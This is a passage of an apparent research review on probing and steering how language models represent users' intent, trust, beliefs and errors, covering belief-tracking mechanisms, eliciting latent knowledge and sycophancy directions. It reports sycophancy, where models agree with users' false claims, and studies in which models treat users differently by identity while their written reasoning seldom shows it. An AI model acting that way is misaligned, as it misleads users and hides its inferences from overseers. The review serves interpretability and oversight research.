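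So the cosine of 0.91 is good evidence that these models give linked answers to these questions about these conversations, but weak evidence that they cannot represent a well-intentioned person who believes little.

### Users who would break the link

The easiest check would be to drop the adversarial prompts and recalculate the directions from the real chats. Few adversarial users would remain, so the intent direction would be noisy, but the directions for trust, tolerance and interaction style would still be worth comparing.

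A better check needs conversations in which intent and credulity vary independently, for example:

| | Takes the assistant's word | Asks for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Means well | "I can't sleep. You know best, so just tell me what to buy." | "I can't sleep. Those trials look tiny. Why should I believe them?" |
| Means harm | "I want pensioners to think this cures dementia. You know best, so just write the advert." | "I want pensioners to think this cures dementia. Why should I believe your advert would work?" |

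The researcher would find the trust direction using only well-meaning users, and the intent direction separately among sceptical users and trusting users. If the two attributes only occurred together in the original data, the cosine between the directions should fall far below 0.9. If it stays near 0.9, the model merges them. One could then steer the model's representation of a well-meaning sceptic towards trust and ask it about the user's intent. If the model separates the two attributes, its answer should not change.

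Matched messages of this kind already exist. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of customer messages for 540 everyday decisions to test whether assistants with a hidden sales goal target vulnerable people. The messages in each pair differ by one sentence, in which the customer either writes "I don't really understand how these things work" or claims to know them in some detail. Adding a second sentence that varies the customer's aim would give the four cells of the table.

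Some evidence suggests that models register scepticism in users who mean no harm. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three models about settled science and varied only the attitude the user expressed. Probes distinguished strongly sceptical users from neutral ones perfectly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 72% of the time in Mistral-7B. Cheon concludes that Mistral largely fails to represent the scepticism. That seems too strong, since Mistral began to respond to the doubt after it had mounted for five turns and must therefore have registered something.

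A probe could get the perfect scores merely by recognising the added sentences. Cheon also included users who were concerned but not sceptical, and they barely changed the models' answers. But the probes never had to tell concerned users from sceptical ones, which would have been a harder and more useful test. The sceptical users also doubted climate science, which is different from doubting the assistant.

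Even if intent and trust lie along different directions, changing one alone may be difficult. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five models to recommend films, using a crossed design to vary hints about race, gender and age, such as a mention of a festival or a piece of slang. When a conversation contained two kinds of hint, the change in activations was largely the sum of the changes for each kind alone, but the change in recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the corresponding sum. Whether removing the direction for one kind of hint left the other's influence intact depended on the model and the attribute.

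Trust also isn't quite the same as persuadability, because someone who trusts a reliable assistant may have good reasons to. Measuring persuadability would require another turn in the conversations, in which the assistant supports its claim with either a sound trial or only a confident tone. A credulous user would accept the claim in both cases, a sensible user only with the trial, and a stubborn user in neither case. The attribute "trust in AI" would probably group the sensible user with the stubborn one.

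### Stated cues and natural ones

One way to build such conversations is to have users state their attributes. Holmov and colleagues tested this by putting statements like "I don't really trust AI answers" before ordinary requests and training probes on the result. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which weights every option equally, so always guessing the most common one scores badly. Guessing scores about 0.34 here.

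In Llama, the probes scored 0.99 on new requests with stated cues and 0.43 on natural conversations. The results for Qwen and OLMo were almost the same. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred much better between the two settings, scoring 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on stated cues.

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the test changed the request but reused the same four phrasings for each option, so a probe could score well by recognising those phrasings. The fall to 0.43 may also exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of cue, because the labels changed too. The correct label for stated cues is what the user said, while for natural conversations it is the model's own multiple-choice belief, which was very weak for some attributes. Still, the other probes reached 0.70 on the same natural labels, so there was a signal that the probes trained on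 stated cues mostly missed.

This casts doubt on earlier work that trained probes on artificial users. In the best-known example, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard that shows people what a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot has inferred about them. They had language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes on 13,900 of these conversations. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on role-played conversations they hadn't seen.

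Users could also steer the model by changing the dashboard's readings. In a test with 30 questions for each attribute, the answers shifted in the expected direction 93% to 100% of the time. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

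The drop to 0.43 doesn't apply directly to role-played conversations, which are closer to real life than one-line announcements. But a model told to play a wealthy user is likely to exaggerate the signs of wealth. Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, raised the problem in a talk, using the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe classifies the writer as wealthy, but it may be detecting words associated with wealth rather than the writer's own wealth. A useful control would be a message from a man complaining that his neighbour owns a Rolls-Royce. Successful steering doesn't show which of the two the probe detects, since pushing a model towards words associated with poverty could also make it suggest cheaper flights.

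Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging any probe against what simple features of the input already predict, which Garg calls the floor, and against the best that anyone could do with the whole input, the ceiling:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If counting words identifies wealthy users 96% of the time, for example, a probe's 97% accuracy reveals very little about the model. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on user demographics, using a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Without such a comparison, the high accuracy of the dashboard's probes can't establish that the language model had a user model.

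Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tried to avoid these problems by training on what models do with information about a user. They wrote system prompts that each revealed one of 80 user attributes, such as how often the user exercises, and kept only the cases where the model's answer reflected that attribute. Then they trained a decoder, a copy of the model that takes in activations and answers questions about them in plain language. They gave it activations only from the user's message, which didn't mention the attribute, so it couldn't simply detect the phrase that revealed it.

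The decoder was tested on real conversations whose participants had reported their gender. For Llama-3.1-8B, it matched the participants' own answers 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on the participants' answers did. This supports the distinction between a user's attributes and the model's beliefs about them, although the figures are modest for an attribute as basic as gender.

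Their steering results show that changing a decoder's output can leave much of the model's representation of the user untouched, even when the decoder reads attributes well. One version of the decoder used activations from a single middle layer, and another used all layers. Both read attributes about equally well. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the decoder output a different attribute. This usually changed the model's behaviour when they used the all-layer version, but had much less effect on behaviour when they used the single-layer version.

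Newer models also carry information about their users. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that turns a model's activations into written descriptions and back again. In tests on Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the descriptions included traits such as the user's gender. None of these readouts has yet been used to compare what a user wants with how easily the user is misled.

### Probes for persuasion

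Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, studied credulity through its results. They trained separate probes on Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another, to predict three things: whether the attempt succeeded, the listener's personality, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o generated the training conversations, with only about 100 examples for each label. Llama read these conversations but did not take part in them, so the probes concern how it represents two other speakers rather than how a persuader represents its target.

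Predicting success worked best. On artificial conversations, the probe separated successes from failures perfectly by the second-last turn. On real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, it did best at turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people usually said whether they would give. It did considerably worse before that. This suggests that the probe mostly detects people announcing a decision. To detect persuadability, a probe would have to work before the decision and predict who gives in to a poor argument, since donating after hearing a good reason isn't a mistake.

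The probes estimated extraversion slightly better than asking Llama or GPT-4.1 Nano directly, but did worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Low agreeableness or high neuroticism in turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who would refuse to donate, but high agreeableness was a poor predictor of who would agree. A model might therefore have a usable signal for resistance without having one for credulity.

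In a conversation that ended in a donation, the agreeableness probe's score dropped sharply when the listener asked a clarifying question. Jaipersaud and colleagues suspect that the probe misclassified a request for information as resistance. A single axis for trust and intent would produce the same confusion of doubt with ill will.

The probe's results on rhetorical strategy were closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than Llama's own answers were. Appeals to credibility dominated in both the probe's and GPT-4.1 Nano's results. It is unclear how meaningful this agreement is, because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a speaker was using (a kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

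### Users whom a model recognises

None of these users are people the model could recognize. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied what happens when the model is given the user's identity. They ran Claude with 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities, and invented people with ordinary jobs. The user's name and email address appeared in the background information that a coding assistant normally receives, and the tasks had nothing to do with the user.

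The average effects were small. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence that it would act as it had just predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI researchers. The effects were much larger for some individuals. On borderline harmful requests, it showed suspicion of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, 7.3 points less often than of an ordinary user. It showed suspicion of Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI, 14 points more often, and gave her substantive help 13 points less often.

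The axis that places sceptical users near adversarial ones might explain this result, but the result concerns one person, and a model will associate a public figure with many things besides scepticism. The same study also found large differences among people who all work on AI safety, which a single axis from trust to hostility wouldn't obviously predict.

Claude's written reasoning referred to recognising the user in only 0.84% of the trials the researchers inspected. In a comparison of 24 models from several companies, the reasoning of the newest GPT and Claude models hardly ever referred to it, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash's reasoning referred to it 63% of the time. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to find out what it has inferred about a user.

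Here too, stating an attribute had a different effect from leaving the model to infer it. The models referred to the user much more in their reasoning when the prompt said only that the user worked on AI alignment than when it gave a famous name. Turning reasoning off also reduced the effect on behaviour more when the attribute was stated. Zhong and colleagues measured only behaviour. Running probes for intent and trust on the same conversations would show whether the extra suspicion of a known critic goes with a change in one or both.

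## Telling what someone believes from what is true

A false belief is the simplest kind of mistake, since it involves only one fact and one person who has it wrong. It is also easier to study than a user's trust or intent, because a researcher who writes a story decides what is true in it and what each character believes, and so knows the right label for a probe.

### Finding a character's belief

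*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained some probes to detect whether the statement was true and others to detect whether Noor believed it. The two answers differ only when Noor misses the swap, so a probe that detects the truth predicts her belief correctly only half the time.

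Each probe covered one attention head, one of the units in a layer's attention part. Probes on many heads accurately identified what was true. Most probes did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the best heads towards the state "Noor believes this and it is false". When she had missed the swap, the model's accuracy about her belief rose from 33% to 66%, while random directions had no effect. When she had seen it, accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so steering seems to have mostly shifted this model's answers from one option to the other.

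The steering result also doesn't separate beliefs from wants. Noor wants oat milk in the pitcher, she put it there, and when she misses the swap she believes it is still there. Steering the model towards "oat milk" could strengthen its representation of her belief, her want or just the pitcher's earlier contents. Any of these would raise accuracy when her belief is false and lower it when her belief is true. Zhu and colleagues also found that the belief directions depend partly on the words stating the character's desires. That makes sense if the model infers the belief from the whole story, but it means the directions may not represent belief alone.

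*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) probed 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families with the same kind of story. Probes read the true state with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. They read the character's belief with only about 60% accuracy in Pythia-12B and 80% in Llama-2-13B.

The readings of the character's belief also generally got worse when the researchers specified that the statement was about the end of the story, added ten random tokens, or inserted an irrelevant statement from another story. None of these changes what Noor believes at the end. Readings of the true state stayed about 95% accurate even with the irrelevant statement. So a drop in a probe's reading of someone's belief may come from a change in wording rather than a change in what the person believes.

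Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions of a story right 47% of the time without steering and 91% of the time when steered with a difference in means. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that this direction represents taking another agent's perspective. However, steering also improved answers to control stories where the pitcher's contents never change, so nobody's perspective matters. The difference in means may partly be a direction for answering correctly.

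### How a model looks up who believes what

Probes don't show how a model gets from the story to its answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct by activation patching. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup. It seems to work like this:

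1. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second. Bob, the bottle and the beer are "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's ID and the cup's ID next to the drink's own ID. The copies work like an address.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their IDs to the final token. Attention matches them to the address and brings back the drink's ID, "second".
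4. The model uses that ID to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. For their best evidence, they wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, then copied the final token's activation from that story into the original one. The model answered "tea" when they copied it after layer 56, but "beer" when they copied it between layers 34 and 52, although "beer" is the wrong answer in both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the activation at those layers must have carried "first" rather than the name of a drink.

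If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another code for that relation. Between layers 24 and 31, it uses the code to look up information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what it retrieves in this step.

In the stories where neither character can see the other, nobody holds a false belief. Bob knows about his own drink, and the correct answer to what he believes about Carla's is "unknown". Much of this mechanism therefore tracks who did what. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from test scores. It finds that once models have a reliable record of the state of the world, they have much less remaining difficulty with beliefs than earlier scores suggested.

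### One store and two selectors

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give models text in which a person's belief contradicts the truth. A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the sentences in either order, and then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The main experiments used Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

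The researchers looked for subspaces, meaning small sets of directions, that control the answer. They kept the model frozen and trained each subspace so that copying just that part of the activation from another run would make the model answer with the other run's colour.

The model seems to store a colour in the same way whether it is something Anna believes or a fact. A subspace trained to change answers about her belief also changed answers about the real cup, with an effect 89% to 95% as strong. If the model stored her beliefs and the facts in separate places, the effect on answers about the real cup should have been small. Training on reality and testing on belief gave similar results, with 85% in OLMo-2. With materials instead of colours, the figure was 94%.

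The distinction appears at the end of the question, where the model selects which colour to use. To show this, the researchers copied a small part of the model's activation from a separate text about another object in another colour, such as "Ben believes the hat is green", into the question "The cup is", which the models usually answer with the real colour. The answer changed to blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be, in 100% of cases. This indicates that the copied part carried something like "answer with the belief", since a copied colour would have changed the answer to green. Copying the corresponding part from a text about reality changed answers about Anna's belief to red, the real colour, also in 100% of cases.

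A simplified version of the mechanism is:

answer = b × (colour in the belief sentence) + r × (colour in the reality sentence)

The belief selector sets b to 1 and r to 0, and the reality selector does the opposite. The model represents both colours in the same format, so a method for editing one also works on the other. Changing b and r changes which colour the model reports without changing the colours themselves.

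The selectors are also distinct from each other. Using the wrong selector had at most 28% of the effect of using the right one. The closest directions in the two subspaces are about 74 to 79 degrees apart, but this is weaker evidence because random subspaces would also be nearly perpendicular.

Steele and colleagues also removed the selectors from ordinary runs, without copying anything in. In OLMo-2, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 60% to 0% and from 77% to 2%, respectively. The answers moved towards the other colour. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed very little. This is good evidence that the models use the selectors.

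One control failed. Adding the belief selector to a question already about a belief should change nothing, but it sometimes disrupted Qwen's answer. The researchers attribute this to activations slightly outside the normal range. All of these results come from a small set of sentence templates.

### Readable in one place, separable in another

A probe alone would have given a misleading picture of where the model separates belief from reality. At the colour word, a linear probe in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perfectly distinguished belief sentences from reality sentences in layers 1 to 28, as expected, because the words just before the colour differ. But intervening on the stored colour changed answers about both belief and reality. Someone who saw only the probe result might conclude that the model stores beliefs separately from facts. The intervention alone could also mislead, by suggesting that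 the model doesn't distinguish them at all.

The same thing could happen with wants and errors. Suppose a researcher steers an assistant's representation of what the man with insomnia wants, and its representation of his mistake changes too. The researcher may have edited stored information that both representations share, and the model may still separate the want from the mistake when it answers a question. To find out, the researcher would also have to intervene where the model processes the question.

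Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the model has to infer. In these stories, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. In the models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on either stated or inferred beliefs kept 74% to 97% of its effect when applied to the other kind. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for stated beliefs kept only 47% of its effect when applied to inferred ones, while the subspace for inferred beliefs kept 89% when applied to stated ones.

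Changing which painter Carol saw flipped the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about what someone saw almost never changed a stated belief. So the model arrives at the two kinds of belief differently but stores them in much the same place. That overlap is more encouraging than the result for user traits, where probes trained on stated cues did badly on natural conversations. But Carol's belief can be inferred from explicit text in one step, and a user's belief may take many more.

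The selector also works for contexts other than beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that subspaces trained on one kind of context (beliefs, fiction, the past or hypotheticals) also controlled the others, with transfer scores of 0.71 to 0.89. The model processes "Anna believes the cup is blue" rather like "in the painting, the cup is blue".

This mechanism doesn't have to mark Anna as mistaken, since a painting of a blue cup isn't an error. To represent her mistake, the model would have to compare the colour Anna has in mind with the real one and record that they differ. A model could therefore keep beliefs and facts apart without having an "error" direction for a probe to find. The experiments didn't look for a feature that records this difference.

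### Looking for the truth and finding an opinion

Reading the truth from a model is harder when the model also represents what people believe. In 2021, Christiano and two co-authors introduced an approach called eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to find what a model represents as true even when its output is false. One way is to train a probe on questions people can answer and then use it on questions they can't.

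People supply the labels used to train a probe, so a feature for "this is true" and a feature for "a person would say this is true" fit the labels equally well wherever people are right. Researchers call a probe that finds the second feature a human simulator. Suppose an overseer trains a probe on easy questions about sleep but wrongly believes, like the man with insomnia, that the supplement works. A human simulator would confirm this mistake, whereas a truth probe would reveal it.

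One response is to do without labels. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The model reads a question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and the probe gives each version a probability. Training minimises:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain outputs, such as a probability of 0.5 for everything.

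In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that truth is only one of many features that pass this test. Any yes-or-no property of a question can pass, such as whether a woman called Alice would answer "yes". If the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when she would, and the reverse when she wouldn't, the loss is (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0 for every question, however often Alice is wrong.

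The proof doesn't establish which feature training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each. Unsupervised probes, which had found the review's sentiment without these additions, now predicted Alice's opinion and did no better than chance on the sentiment. Probes trained with correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so it could still be read from the model, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

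In a subtler version, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer for a new text about a company. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

These probes may not be detecting a representation of Alice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film experiment may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the final answer. In the company experiment, Alice gives the answer, so her answer is also what the model would probably write next, and the probe could be detecting the model's own output rather than its representation of her.

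### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" did. For example, Bob takes the largest city in a region for its capital, or accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, so he agrees that 25 + 31 = 66. Systematic mistakes like these are closer to a bias than a single false belief about a cup is.

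The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model's output matches the truth, then tested them on prompts with Bob, where the two often differ. Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Using the same floor-and-ceiling formula as Garg, they then calculated how much of the gap each probe closed between a probe trained on Bob's answers (the floor) and one trained on Alice's (the ceiling). The best method closed 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it scored 0.79, which closed about three quarters of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87.

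Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in this harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data. Another unsupervised method fell from 54% to 36%. The main advantage of unsupervised methods is that they can train on all the data without labels, but here the extra data made both methods perform worse. Bob's answers probably gave the probes another consistent pattern to learn, which is the problem Farquhar and colleagues found.

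The success of the labelled probes shows that a model can retain the truth while producing someone else's systematic error. It is weaker evidence against human simulators, because the labels were correct and did not come from Bob. The probes had to avoid copying the model's output, but they didn't have to avoid copying a labeller's mistakes. For most of the models, the researchers also made only a small change to the weights. When they retrained all the weights, the best probe's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%.

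Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, that a truth probe can also fail as a conversation goes on. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to detect whether an answer was factual, but the probes' outputs reversed after they told the model that it was "opposite day". They therefore retrained the probes with examples from opposite day, so that the probes had to identify factual answers whichever way the model was answering.

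The new probes also failed. When the researchers gave the model a conversation in which an AI talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god, the probes came to rate false answers to related questions as more factual than true ones. They still worked on unrelated science questions. Conversations written by other models had the same effect, but a story clearly labelled as science fiction had a much smaller one. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the probes' readings swung back and forth.

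Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing. This resembles the human simulator problem, except that the probe finds what the current role would say. It also limits what one can conclude from the models trained to err, because a probe can work despite the kind of error its designers anticipated and still fail on another. A direction for a user's mistakes could change in the same way over a long conversation, and a researcher who tested it only on single messages wouldn't notice.

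Even a perfect probe of this kind could only reveal what the model represents as true. Anthropic implanted false facts in models through further training and found that those contradicting basic knowledge about the world could still be distinguished from genuine knowledge. A plausible falsehood that a model has fully absorbed may not be distinguishable, in which case the model would contain no separate record of the truth for a probe to find.

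### From beliefs to wants

Most of this evidence concerns simple facts, such as the colour of a cup or the contents of a pitcher. The insomniac's belief that the supplement works is about roughly this kind of fact, but his habit of counting only the good nights is a process that produces beliefs. The closest thing to that habit in these experiments is Bob's rules, which the researchers had to train into the models.

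Researchers have studied wants less than beliefs. Bortoletto and colleagues say their method could be adapted to desires, intentions and preferences, but leave this to future work. Steele and colleagues tested their selector on nine kinds of context, which include beliefs, dreams and paintings but not wants.

Adding wants would be easy. A model could read "Anna wants the cup to be blue. She believes it is red. In reality it is green", and then answer a question about each colour. If it has a separate selector for wants, removing the belief selector should make it fail questions about what Anna thinks but not questions about what she wants. If it fails both, it uses at least some of the same machinery to select wants and beliefs. Either result would be informative even if the model stores all three colours in the same place.

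Predicting what someone will do is a harder test because it requires knowing both what they want and what they believe. Zhu and colleagues had models predict what characters like Noor would do next. Steering Mistral along the belief directions raised its accuracy from 30% to 40% when the character had missed the change. The researchers didn't report whether steering also changed the model's view of what the character wanted. They could have tested this by asking the model what the character wanted after each story. If the model changed its prediction of what Noor would do but still said that she wanted oat milk for her customer, steering would have changed the belief the model attributed to her but not the want.

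## Agreeing with a user who is wrong

A model can represent Noor's belief that there is oat milk in the pitcher without adopting it. But assistants often adopt the beliefs of their own users. If the man with insomnia writes that he is fairly sure the supplement works, an assistant may tell him he is right, even if it would otherwise have said the supplement doesn't work. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy.

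Sycophancy is a bias in the model's own answers, so a direction that controls it needn't represent anything about the user. But the user's claim has to pass through the network to affect the answer, so researchers can trace it to find out whether the network represents the claim separately from the answer the model would have given by itself.

### Two kinds of agreement

Researchers looked for a single sycophancy direction in early steering experiments and later with persona vectors, a method that automatically finds directions for character traits. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, instead sorted replies by whether the user's claim is true and whether the assistant agrees with it.

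| | The user's claim is true | The user's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The assistant disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 is being sycophantic only if it knows the right answer. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model answers reliably when nobody states an opinion. The correct answer had to be about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and to appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled answers. The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. Some replies also praised the user, for example by calling a mathematics professor brilliant for asking about 18 − 12.

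The researchers computed directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise by taking the difference in mean activations between replies that showed each behaviour and all other replies. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and their cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, though they partly realigned after layer 30. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

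Steering mainly changed the behaviour it was aimed at. The table gives the average change in that behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the other two.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.63 (other: 1.02) | 8.67 (other: 0.40) | 9.34 (other: 0.42) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.40 (other: 1.51) | 4.13 (other: 0.24) | 3.86 (other: 0.00) |
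| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.09 (other: 0.55) | 7.55 (other: 2.20) | 38.75 (other: 7.89) |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours have distinct representations that can be steered independently. They think a single sycophancy direction worked in earlier studies because a difference in means computed from examples that mix several behaviours overlaps with each of them.

### Two ordinary features would look the same

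A model could have this geometry without a feature for sycophantic agreement. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, gets the same cosines from two more general features: whether the reply agrees with the user, and whether the user's claim is true.

Let *a* be the direction for agreement and *t* a perpendicular direction for the truth of the claim. Measured from the overall average, the four kinds of reply are then:

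| | The user's claim is true | The user's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant agrees | a + t | a − t |
| The assistant disagrees | −a + t | −a − t |

Suppose all four are equally common. The published counts for one model fit this, with 10,000 sycophantic agreements, 10,000 genuine ones and 20,000 disagreements. The four entries add up to zero, so the average of the three that aren't sycophantic agreement is −(a − t)/3. Subtracting it from a − t gives the sycophantic direction, and the same steps give the genuine one:

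sycophantic direction = 4/3 × (a − t)
genuine direction = 4/3 × (a + t)

The cosine between them depends only on the lengths of *a* and *t*:

cosine = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

The cosine is 0.99 if *t* is 7% as long as *a*, and 0.07 if *t* is 93% as long. So the published split would appear if early layers represented agreement but hardly represented truth, and later layers represented both about equally strongly.

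The same account explains how well the directions classify replies. When *t* is tiny, the sycophantic direction separates agreement from disagreement, but not sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. A sycophantic reply would reliably score above the disagreements, which make up two thirds of the other replies, and above the genuine agreements half the time, for an AUROC of at most about 0.83. The published early scores are roughly 0.6 to 0.8. When *t* is as long as *a*, sycophantic replies score highest on *a* − *t* and genuine agreements on *a* + *t*, so both classifications can be nearly perfect.

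Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed one behaviour's directions from the activations. They could still detect the other behaviours in later layers, but in early layers removing one kind of agreement made the other harder to detect. Two general features would also produce this pattern, because removing a − t leaves a + t intact when these two directions are perpendicular and removes most of it when they are nearly parallel.

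It is less clear that the second feature represents whether the user's claim is true. When an assistant agrees with a claim, its reply is true or false along with the claim, so the feature could instead represent whether the reply is correct. Adding a third direction for the reply's correctness leaves the form of the formula unchanged, but the sum of the two truth directions replaces *t*. The model rarely gave sycophantic answers to these questions unless steered, so the researchers probably supplied most of the sycophantic replies, and the feature may reflect an error in the text the model had just read. Replies that correctly disagree with the user could distinguish the two possibilities, because the claim is false and the reply is true.

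If the feature does concern the claim, the simpler account favors separability. An assistant would represent whether the man is right about the supplement separately from whether it is agreeing with him. That would be more useful to an overseer than a dedicated sycophancy feature, because the representation of his error would also be present when the assistant corrected him.

### Steering from a ceiling

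One feature for agreement could also produce the steering results, so they are not a strong reply to the simpler account. The unsteered model answered almost every question in the controlled test correctly. Half the claims were true, so genuine agreement started near 50%, the highest rate possible, and sycophantic agreement started near 0%. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, the only direction in which each had much room to move.

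Suppose a direction made the model agree with anything. Adding it would make the model accept false claims, but genuine agreement couldn't rise because the model already accepted every true claim. Subtracting it would make the model reject true claims, but sycophantic agreement couldn't fall because it was already zero. Each intervention would seem to change only its target, so the side effects of 1.02 and 0.40 points are weak evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate.

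Removing the other behaviours' directions before steering doesn't solve this. If *a* − *t* and *a* + *t* are perpendicular, removing *a* + *t* from *a* − *t* leaves it unchanged, so it still contains all of *a*. The result for praise is stronger because praise could vary independently of agreement.

A better test uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. In one example, the user suspects that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport. Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in 6.2%. The researchers didn't filter the questions by whether the model knew the answers. Adding each direction changed these rates by the following percentage points:

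| Direction added | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Praise | +0.2 | 0.0 |

In this table, false claims responded more to one agreement direction and true claims responded more to the other. A single general push towards agreement would not easily produce this pattern. It would raise the model's readiness to agree by the same amount on every question, so whichever claims were closer to acceptance should have responded more to both directions. The pattern suggests that the model combines agreement with some record of whether the claim is true when it answers.

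But the effects are small. A change of 2.9 points is about 71 of the 2,451 answers, and it took a steering strength of 32, compared with 4 in the controlled test. Vennemeyer and colleagues score selectivity by dividing the intended change by the largest side effect, counting any side effect below one point as one point. On TruthfulQA, the best score for sycophantic agreement was 4.5, which came from subtracting its direction, and the best for genuine agreement was 2.9.

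Results from longer conversations were mixed. When users kept pressing a false assumption, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

### Following an opinion to the answer

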